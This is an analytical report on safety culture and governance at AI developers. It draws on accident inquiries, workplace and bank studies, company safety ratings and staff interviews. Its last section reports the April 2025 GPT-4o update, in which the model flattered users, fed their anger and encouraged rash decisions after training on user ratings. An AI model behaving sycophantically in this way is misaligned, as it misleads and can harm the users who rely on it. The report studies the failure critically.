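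The inquiries offer little support for another objection to a separate unit, that everyone else may come to think safety is somebody else's job. Marshall's managers saw the O-rings as their own responsibility, and that was part of the trouble, because they tried to resolve the problem without telling anyone above them.

The case for separation is that knowing about a danger does not help much if speaking up is bad for your career. Lund knew what his engineers thought, but he was also one of the managers who had to keep Marshall satisfied. The staff of an independent safety authority would not have had this conflict of interest. The Columbia board cited the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which controls work on submarine hulls, as a model. According to Kroll and colleagues, the only submarine under that programme to be lost was the Scorpion, after the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its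 overhaul to return it to service sooner. (What sank the Scorpion is still disputed.)

Vaughan had described this dilemma in a 1990 article on NASA's safety units. The inquiries support dividing the work so that people close to a project look for dangers, and someone whose pay and promotion are decided outside the project rules on whether it may break a safety rule. The Challenger commission recommended a similar arrangement, with a strong central authority and a working-level panel. At an AI company, a tester on the training team might find that a model fails a release test, and an officer outside the team would have to approve any exception. The chief executive could overrule the officer, but only in writing.

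This conclusion is based on organisations that failed. The separation between safety staff and the programmes they oversee can also weaken over time. NASA set up a separate safety office after Challenger, but by 2003 the shuttle's safety staff again depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

### Applying the lessons to AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that its developers have to invent safety from scratch. They use Challenger as one example of why a culture that permits dissent is no substitute for authority, since the engineers could speak at length the evening before the launch and still be overruled. They are also sceptical of appointing an official critic. Experiments with teams found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues regard the criticism as a formality. To be useful, a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation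 and influence over the decision.

When Roger Boisjoly argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, he had no agreed temperature limit to rely on. The technology industry offers a model for agreeing on limits in advance. Google and other firms employ site reliability engineers, who keep online services running and agree on an "error budget" with managers. If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once failures have used up that time, the team delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a written review.

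Error budgets work partly because companies can measure downtime and their customers dislike it. Many of the dangers that AI safety staff study can't be measured this way, and customers don't object to them. Kroll and colleagues recognise that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure to improve safety has to come from outside the company, for instance from regulation. They also regard speculative disasters as a distraction from present harms. Someone who thinks those disasters are plausible can still accept the lessons about authority, but will find the history of accidents less helpful.

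AI developers have far fewer thoroughly investigated accidents to learn from than aviation does, and even NASA had too few flights to judge its risks by counting disasters. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. That record was almost certain if the managers were right, but it was still 79% likely if the engineers were, so it could not show which estimate was correct. An AI developer's record may be even less informative because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

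NASA could at least test a physical joint in the cold, and its earlier flights had covered a known range of temperatures. AI developers can test a model, but they have a harder time saying which conditions of use their tests have covered. They may therefore have to learn more from near misses and from how they make ordinary decisions.

Outside auditors could help with this before an accident happens. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent experts access to AI companies' confidential information, including governance records and interviews with staff, so they can assess how the companies make safety decisions. (Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes such audits.) Unlike an accident inquiry, auditors could also examine launches that went well and find out whether anyone had objected to them.

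## Statistical studies of safety climate, chief risk officers and AI company ratings

Accident inquiries examine organisations where something went badly wrong. To learn whether those organisations were unusual, researchers have to measure the same features in organisations that had no accidents. They have done this for ordinary workplaces, nuclear plants and banks, where they can count injuries, shutdowns or losses. AI developers are fewer and disclose less, and the main comparisons discussed here are ratings that experts compile largely from published documents.

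### Safety climate and injuries

Safety culture includes assumptions that people take for granted, which a questionnaire cannot easily measure, so researchers usually measure safety climate instead. Safety climate is workers' current impression of how much their managers value safety. A questionnaire might ask whether a supervisor ignores the rules when a job is running late.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. Groups of workers with higher safety climate scores tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about –0.4. Climate scores therefore account statistically for about 16% of the variation in injuries between groups. No other factor in the analysis had a stronger link with injuries.

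The link was less than half as strong for individual workers' impressions. This is partly because one worker may answer gloomily after a bad week, and averaging over 30 workers removes most of that noise. Many of the studies also asked the same people about climate and injuries at the same time. Someone who dislikes their employer may describe a worse climate and remember more injuries, which would create a correlation even if climate had no effect.

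Safety climate scores and accidents can also be correlated because accidents change workers' attitudes. Suppose two warehouses have equally careful managers, and a worker in one breaks his leg through bad luck. A survey the following month may find that his colleagues trust their managers less. That warehouse would then have the lower climate score, although its climate was no worse before the accident.

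To test whether injuries affect climate scores, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the climate survey from those that counted them afterwards. Past injuries predicted an organisation's climate score better than the score predicted later injuries, so some of the correlation probably arises because injuries lower the score. Scores still predicted later injuries to some extent, but this does not prove that climate caused them, because a dangerous site may have many injuries both before and after its workers give it a low score.

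Experiments are more informative about causes. In *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety*, Zohar (2002) gave supervisors at a maintenance facility, and their managers, weekly feedback on how often the supervisors talked to workers about safety. These supervisors began to discuss safety more, while those in comparison groups did not, and this reduced minor injuries and raised climate scores. The experiment was small and covered one site, but it supports the view that what managers ask about affects how carefully people work.

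These results concern common injuries, and a company can be good at preventing those while neglecting the risk of a catastrophe. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel chaired by former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving personal injury rate for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Workers also have a personal reason to avoid injuries, whereas staff at an AI developer mostly study harm to other people. The workplace studies are therefore weak evidence about how much a better safety climate would reduce the dangers of AI.

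### Nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because its worst accidents are rare and would mostly harm outsiders. *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey of nearly 2,900 employees at 63 sites, almost all the US sites then operating. It compared their answers with records that did not depend on employees' memories, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and the regulator's assessments.

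Sites with better survey results tended to perform better in the same period, but the evidence that the survey predicted later performance was weaker. Staff at a plant that has just had an unplanned shutdown know about it when they answer the survey, so here too the correlation may partly reflect the effect of events on attitudes.

Even 63 sites is a small sample for this purpose. If the correlation in such a sample is 0.3, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.5. Researchers who compare many survey topics with many measures of performance will also find some links by chance. With nine topics and ten measures, for example, they would expect four or five of the 90 correlations to pass the usual test of significance even if none was real.

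None of these plants had a meltdown, so the study could only test whether culture was related to smaller problems that might precede one. The researchers worked for the nuclear regulator and the industry's own safety body, and both organisations had an interest in showing that their attention to culture was worthwhile. But an outsider would have struggled to get nearly every plant in the country to take part.

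### Chief risk officers in banks

Climate surveys reveal little about whether anyone senior speaks for safety. Banks provide better evidence, because many of them have a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for measuring and limiting the bank's potential losses. Listed American banks also disclose their top executives' pay, which researchers can use to estimate how important the risk officer is.

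Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk management at about 70 large American banking groups from 1995 to 2010. A group scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. The index also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent directors had banking experience.

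Groups with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average fall in a group's share price on the worst 5% of trading days (about 12 days a year). Groups that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that low risk caused the high score. But a cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would be more a sign of the board's caution than a cause of lower risk.

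In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional signs of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. The findings support the case for an independent safety authority, although Aebi and colleagues measured returns to shareholders, who can do well at a bank that puts others at risk.

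In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that after a bank appointed a chief risk officer, it tended to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later proved dangerous. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults.) They suggested that the new risk officers favoured these products because they saw their job as increasing profit for a given amount of risk, and that traders became less careful because they thought someone else was now watching the risks.

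The study compared each bank with itself over time, so lasting differences between banks cannot explain the result. But a change in a bank's plans could, since a bank that intended to expand in derivatives might have hired a risk officer to prepare for the expansion or to reassure regulators.

The three findings seem to conflict, but they could all be true of the same banks, as these imaginary figures show:

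| Bank | Chief risk officer | Complex derivatives | Average fall on worst days | Share price fall in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | $10 billion | 6% | 50% |
| B | Modest pay, reports to chief executive | $16 billion | 6% | 50% |
| C | High pay, reports to board | $14 billion | 4% | 30% |

Banks B and C hold more derivatives than A, which matches Pernell and colleagues' finding. C has the strongest risk officer and the lowest tail risk, as Ellul and Yerramilli would expect. It also loses less in the crisis than B, as in Aebi and colleagues' study. C could keep its risk low despite its derivatives by using some of them to offset other risks, or by refusing the worst ones.

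If that is roughly what happened, appointing a risk officer is a poor measure of the officer's influence, and pay, reporting line and power to refuse are better ones. Creating a post for a head of safety might even make an AI developer's product teams less careful. A bank's board also has more reason to listen to a risk officer, who protects the bank's owners from losses, than an AI developer's board has to listen to safety staff, whose work partly protects outsiders.

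### How raters score AI developers

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria they adapted from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. They scored each criterion from 0%, when the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

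The overall scores are low, with a median of 18% and a high of 34%, scored by Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and this best available score is widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries but have not done so, whereas good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

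Governance makes up a quarter of the total score. Audit and oversight each count for 20% of the governance score and culture for 10%, so culture makes up only 2.5% of the total. A criterion on whether the company has an executive risk officer makes up less than 1%. These weights reflect the raters' judgement, since nobody has measured how much each practice reduces the risk from AI.

Culture has three equal parts: leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, attention to risk in daily work, and protection for staff who speak up. Oversight covers whether the board has a committee overseeing risk decisions and whether another governing body also oversees them. Audit covers internal and external auditors. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer.

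The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered public documents, test results and news reports on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The published grades are averages.

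Governance and accountability, one of the six areas, has four indicators. One covers the company's legal structure, and the other three cover whistleblowing: how much of its policy the company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether staff can report problems safely in practice. The last indicator comes closest to measuring safety culture. For example, reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

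The table compares the two ratings for five AI developers. The percentages come from the study of safety frameworks, and each audit percentage is the average of the two audit criteria. The last two columns show the Future of Life Institute's governance grades, including those in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December.

| Developer | Culture | Oversight | Audit | Executive risk officer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
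|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | 50% | 50% | 75% | B– | B |
| OpenAI | 20% | 45% | 25% | 0% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 5% | 10% | 0% | C– | C– |
| Meta | 3% | 0% | 5% | 0% | D | D+ |
| xAI | 58% | 0% | 10% | 0% | D | F |

Anthropic ranks first on governance among these five in both ratings, but xAI's results differ sharply. xAI's culture score of 58% was the second highest of all 12 companies, based on a framework in which it says it takes safety seriously, promises to protect whistleblowers and mentions that it may survey employees about future developments in AI. The institute's reviewers, who looked beyond the framework, gave xAI a failing grade on governance and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

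### What documents leave out

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, although the company had promised in its framework to share test results. They also give a company credit for promising an audit without checking whether the auditor is competent. Readers can learn from a framework that a risk officer approves each release without learning whether the officer has ever refused one.

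Ratings may be unfairly low for companies that publish little. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all received an F for governance in July 2026. Some reviewers said there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. The lack of reports could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid to speak or that journalists are not investigating.

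The raters have interests of their own. SaferAI, the non-profit whose staff wrote the framework study, measured companies against its own proposal. It had also helped one of them, G42, write its framework, and G42 came third. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if its internal safety work were good.

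A change in grade can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B– between December 2025 and July 2026, while its overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66 out of 4.3. In the same period the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which one reviewer said had weakened frameworks across the industry. The reviewers also praised the framework's detail and outside reviews, and the grade does not show how they weighed these strengths against the dropped promise. The Future of Life Institute itself warns that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

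### Whether ratings predict incidents

Ratings predict incidents only if raters publish them first and companies with worse ratings then have more incidents than the others. xAI's rating appears to have predicted one. In December 2025 the company was the only one of eight to receive an F for current harms. Within weeks, people were using its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and the institute's reviewers cited this when they failed the company again.

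This is weak evidence that the ratings work. A single F assigned at random would have had a one in eight chance of going to xAI, and Grok had already caused public scandals, so the grade may have reflected what was already widely known. The F was also for current harms, a section that includes tests of the models themselves. For governance, xAI received a D at the time, as did Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

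Better-rated companies have had serious problems too. The July 2026 index describes lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots, including OpenAI's. But a company with hundreds of millions of users will face more claims than one with few users, even if its product is equally safe. A fair test of the ratings would have to account for how many people use each system and what they use it for. It would also have to exclude indicators based on past incidents, because otherwise it would partly test whether past incidents predict future ones.

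There may be too few AI companies to test whether ratings predict incidents. With nine companies, the correlation between ratings and incidents would have to be about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and with 12 it would have to be 0.58. The workplace studies covered far more groups and found a correlation of only about 0.4 between safety climate and injuries. Even if AI ratings were just as informative, a comparison of nine companies would probably fail to show it. Neither rating's scores for governance or culture have therefore been shown to predict incidents.

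### Asking the staff

Neither rating includes a survey of staff across AI developers like the one at nuclear plants. The Future of Life Institute sent its 35 questions to the nine companies to answer about themselves, and only five replied. Such answers can show that a reporting channel exists, but not what share of safety staff feel under pressure, which Boeing's 2016 survey measured among the employees who checked its aircraft.

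Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts from leading AI developers, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. On average, respondents agreed that developers should follow all 50 of the proposed practices, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. The results are useful evidence of expert opinion, but they do not show whether developers follow these practices.

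A staff survey would not need to be large. The nuclear study averaged about 46 respondents per site. The same number at each of nine AI developers would total just over 400 people, and if they were chosen at random, each company's result would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. That would be enough to distinguish a company where 30% of staff think raising a safety objection would harm their career from one where 70% do. The survey would also need to ask about particular events, such as the last time a safety finding changed a release, because staff at a company that talks constantly about safety may rate it highly out of loyalty.

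Getting honest answers would be harder. A company that chose the respondents could leave out its critics, while an open invitation might attract mostly people with a grievance. An outside organisation would therefore have to draw the sample from a full staff list, which only the company can provide. Many employees also own shares in their company, and members of a small safety team may worry that managers could identify them from their answers.

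## Interviews and fieldwork on professional cultures in technology companies

Researchers have interviewed staff at technology companies and observed them at work to study why colleagues disagree over whether a problem exists. Surveys reveal little about these disagreements, though they can count the employees who are afraid to report a problem. Most of the interview and fieldwork studies concern people who worked on AI ethics, often called responsible AI, between about 2018 and 2022. These people dealt mainly with fairness, privacy and misuse, not with the dangerous abilities that AI developers now test for.

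### What each occupation accepts as proof of danger

Staff from at least six occupations work together at an AI developer. The table simplifies what each occupation tends to value, and many people belong to more than one.

| Occupation | Good work | Convincing sign of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | A new method or ability that holds up in experiments | An effect that recurs in many runs and has no simpler explanation |
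| Product engineering | A feature that comes out on time and that people use | A fault that engineers can reproduce, or a fall in a measure they follow |
| Security | Finding a weakness before an attacker does | One attack that works |
| Content safety | Less abuse reaching users | Real cases, and figures on how common they are |
| Policy | Rules that the company can keep and defend in public | A likely breach of the law or of a public promise |
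| Alignment research | Understanding and controlling what models aim at | Behaviour in an artificial test that could become serious in a more capable model |

Many alignment researchers came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers will do the most good. Some of them concluded that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and donors close to the movement paid for research on the problem. One donor, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Researchers with friends and a reputation outside the company may find it easier to disagree with their employer. Their colleagues may also suspect that they reached their conclusions before running their tests.

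There is some evidence that people in different occupations describe the same work differently. When Rakova, Yang and colleagues asked people about their work on responsible AI for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), project managers talked about product life cycles and industry trends, while lawyers talked about governance guidelines. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), software developers answered a broad question about "AI safety" by listing specific technical failures in their own systems. Companies can also accept several kinds of evidence. Nvidia's safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, combines test results with interviews in which engineers may mention early warning signs that the tests miss.

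*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes an ethics specialist who recommended software that compares how well a model works for different groups of people. The engineers asked him what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%. If such a test showed that a hiring tool recommends 50% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants, the women's rate would be 84% of the men's, so the tool would pass at 80% and fail at 85%. An engineer would want to know which threshold applies, while an ethics specialist might ask why the rates differ and whether the company should use such a tool at all.

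The engineers have a point, because a team cannot use an open question to decide whether to launch a product. American regulators use 80% as a rule of thumb for hiring, but most uses of AI have no such standard, and a team that picks its own number may stop thinking about the problem after reaching it.

### Ethics staff who have to persuade

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork in the technology industry and interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it their personal mission. The researchers found three widespread beliefs: that the most able people succeed, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions.

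The belief in ability affected how companies treated warnings. Interviewees sometimes described engineers as the people best placed to judge whether a hypothetical harm was realistic, which left the engineers free to dismiss it. Engineers are well placed to judge what the software can do, but they have no special knowledge of how strangers will use it. The belief in markets also limited ethics procedures. One research leader said that staff would ignore any procedure that got in their way without adding value, because nobody could make them follow it.

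Many people did this work without a formal role. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked alone, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Several said that colleagues listened to them because they were senior, and a data scientist who volunteered said that more senior people made the decisions. In several cases, a company created a full-time team after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Some of the volunteers risked their careers to do this. At a workshop the researchers held afterwards, several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled.

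The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had no such veto. Product managers controlled the time and money, so ethics staff had to persuade them. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product, much as the US Army's cyber officers described their work as combat. This approach is less useful when the harm falls on people who do not use the product. Working relationships could also end suddenly. One intern had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

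That intern's company made its money from people using its service. His job was to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than limiting its use would, and he couldn't recall seeing any evidence that strong. NASA's engineers had faced a similar burden of proof.

Some interviewees thought that objecting put them at personal risk. One had started the ethics work at his previous company and left because he expected to have to expose any problem that came up near a launch, with nothing to protect him. Many thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. (She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.)

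A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews, and that the fairness team was too small to audit everything, which was probably true. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

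### Responsibility lost between modules

Engineers build large systems from modules, parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who built AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought dealing with it was somebody else's job. One compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Another, who assembled translation software from existing components, held the client who deployed it responsible for any bias. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users.

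Nobody could build a complex system if everyone had to understand every part, but a harm may depend on how the parts work together. At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model might expect a later team to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. That team might rely on the product's filters to catch requests the model doesn't refuse, and the product team might rely on business customers to control who uses the system. If three such safeguards work independently and each stops 90% of dangerous requests, one request in 1,000 gets through. If each team takes less care because it is counting on the others, and its safeguard stops only half, one in eight gets through.

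*No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several roles, teams or levels of management within a single company share responsibility, it may be impossible to identify anyone answerable for the result.

Widder and Nafus also interviewed people who had seen their companies act on ethical concerns, or had done so themselves. One company's executives cancelled two large contracts for ethical reasons. An engineer on the affected team agreed with the decision, but he learned of it from an announcement and wished he could have taken part. At another company, a client wanted software to track the movements of garment workers. An engineer watched the client's videos, in which people worked from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised that the software would report them for taking a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. This changed what the company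 did, but an auditor might find no record of an objection.

### What a few dozen interviews can show

Like the military and corporate cases, these studies are better at showing how something happens than how often. Suppose that product managers in one organisation in ten routinely consult ethics staff too late. If interviewees always mentioned the problem where it existed, researchers who picked 19 organisations at random would have an 86% chance of hearing about it at least once. But they could not estimate its frequency precisely. Rakova and colleagues found that 42% of their 26 interviewees were volunteers. Even if the interviewees had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 26% to 61%.

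The samples were not random. Researchers found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, so the people they spoke to may have friends and opinions in common. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who refused might have had worse experiences than those who agreed, or no complaints.

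Most interviewees in the studies of ethics staff were describing what happened to their own advice. A product manager who rejected a recommendation might say that it was vague or that the danger was small. Ali and colleagues interviewed only four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. They also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. The 80% would include an auditor whose clients had followed 99 of her 100 recommendations, so it doesn't measure what share of recommendations clients implement.

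Comparable interview studies from inside AI developers appear to be scarce, and it is uncertain how far the older findings apply to these companies. Safety frameworks now require testing before a model is released, which gives safety staff a formal part in launches that many of the ethics staff lacked, but competition between developers has intensified since the interviews took place. The reports of late consultation and missing authority are good reasons to look for the same problems at AI developers, though they do not show that those problems exist there.

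### Comparing the Pentagon with Silicon Valley

In RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, Voss and Ryseff (2022) analysed the language of official documents that the US military and software companies use to establish their cultures. They looked for five types of culture: hierarchy, clan (belonging to a group), market (competition and results), adhocracy (flexibility and experiment) and sense of duty.

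The two communities were furthest apart on sense of duty and far apart on hierarchy. They were closest on clan, notably similar on adhocracy, and fairly close on market. The closeness on clan gives some support to comparing a company's professional groups with military branches, since loyalty to a group seems to matter in both. The gaps on duty and hierarchy suggest that an order from the top will carry less weight in a software company than in an army.

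But these documents record stated values rather than conduct. The small gap on market is another reason for caution, because the Pentagon does not compete for customers.

People in the same company can also disagree strongly. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers in 2020 and 2021, and that at least a third of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. A single description of such a company's culture would leave out some of its engineers' views.

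### An engineer's year at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had founded a software company, worked at OpenAI for about a year and helped build Codex, its coding agent. He described the company in *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, three weeks after leaving. He found more safety work there than readers of the company's critics might expect. Many people were building safety systems, mostly against practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (text that tricks a model into obeying an attacker). Some also worked on more theoretical risks, such as models that seek power. He wrote that OpenAI published little of its safety work and should publish more.

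A month earlier, Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, had described a report on problems with OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety culture. French-Owen's account does not refute such criticism, because a company can employ many safety staff and still overrule them. The two sides may also mean different things by safety. A product engineer might include a hate speech filter, while an alignment researcher might think mainly of controlling future models.

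French-Owen wrote that OpenAI's researchers behaved like "mini-executives" who chose their own projects, and that probably nobody took up problems that seemed boring or already solved. This freedom helps safety research when a danger is interesting, but it helps less with repeating the same tests on every new model.

OpenAI's workforce had grown from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in a year, so about 70% of its employees had arrived after French-Owen. He noticed that longer-serving employees were more likely to see OpenAI as a research laboratory or a non-profit working for the public good. Many of the engineers had come from Meta. Hiring this quickly can change a company's professional culture even if nobody's views change.

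A team of about 17 people built Codex in seven weeks, and French-Owen often worked until midnight. He did not mention a safety review, though OpenAI published a safety assessment when it launched the product. Either the review caused his team little trouble or he didn't think it worth describing. He liked OpenAI and was proud to have worked on Codex, which may have biased him in the company's favour, but he had no obvious reason to invent the safety staff he saw.

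### How scarce researchers gain influence

Some researchers have influence that does not depend on their rank. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, attributes this influence to supply and demand. An AI specialist had told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model, although the number had since grown. Losing a few of them could seriously damage a developer.

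A threat to resign works when the company expects to lose more by ignoring it than by giving in. Suppose delaying a launch would cost a company $30 million and losing a leading researcher would cost it $100 million. If managers think there is a 10% chance that she will resign if they refuse the delay, their expected loss from refusing is $10 million, so they would launch on time. If four such researchers made the same threat, the expected loss would be $40 million and the company would do better to wait. Losing a content-safety specialist might cost only $1 million, so more than 300 of them would have to make the same threat to justify the delay. Leverage therefore depends on having scarce skills, and the people who have them may not be the ones who know most about the danger.

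Curi (2026) reported in the October Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers had changed company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised openly. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers at Anthropic had complicated its attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

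OpenAI replied that it valued internal debate, but that its policy depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to political backlash and scrutiny of safety incidents. Some of the people who credit researchers are researchers themselves. The explanations are also hard to separate because researchers, voters and politicians were all reacting to the same events.

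All of these examples concern politics or government contracts. None shows researchers persuading a company to delay a model, redesign it or cancel its training. Such decisions may be harder to influence because much more money depends on them. Brookings acknowledges that company leaders control the budgets and that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone. Researchers might also have influenced releases without any journalist finding out.

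### Two open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Five of the signatories still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and four of those five signed anonymously.

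OpenAI said it agreed that debate was essential and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The month before the letter, after press reports about agreements that barred former employees from criticising the company, it had begun releasing them from those agreements, so the letter did not cause that change. In 2025 California passed a law protecting employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The law met part of the letter's demands, and companies have to obey it whether or not their researchers threaten to leave.

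Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees backed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, though they were still a minority of the staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company would find it much harder to dismiss 1,000 signatories than the 13 who signed the 2024 letter. But each person risks less by signing with so many others, so a signature is weaker evidence of how much the signatory would sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed in 2024, had been prepared to lose about $1.7 million in OpenAI shares rather than promise not to criticise the company, according to the New York Times.

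Neither letter shows whether its signatories would resign if their employer refused. This matters because a company may respond to a popular letter with a statement of sympathy, but a credible threat of resignations affects its plans for the next model.

### Using the same leverage for pay or speed

The most successful threat by AI staff was made to bring back a chief executive, not to demand more safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The employees may have thought he was the right leader or that the board had behaved badly, but many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt.

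Researchers have also used their scarcity to raise their pay. According to Curi, competition for the most sought-after researchers in 2025 pushed some offers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher with such an offer could ask her employer for a safety review, but she could also ask for an earlier launch or more chips for her own project. Employees who hold shares have a financial reason to want the company to move quickly. Bargaining power therefore makes researchers' professional culture more important, but it doesn't make that culture more cautious.

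Researchers also cannot use the threat of resigning indefinitely. Resigning may draw attention to a danger, as when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns. But he could no longer object in meetings, and his former employer could choose his replacement. Employees who stay can lose their jobs if the company thinks they have broken its rules. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

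## Decisions at OpenAI where product plans met safety advice

Outsiders can follow several decisions at OpenAI in some detail because the company has published accounts of two of its failures and employees have shown internal messages to journalists. Most of these decisions concern ChatGPT, its core product, or the models it runs on. In each case it helps to know who objected and how, which product aim conflicted with their advice, and what the company decided.

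### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

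OpenAI had tested several changes separately before combining them. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

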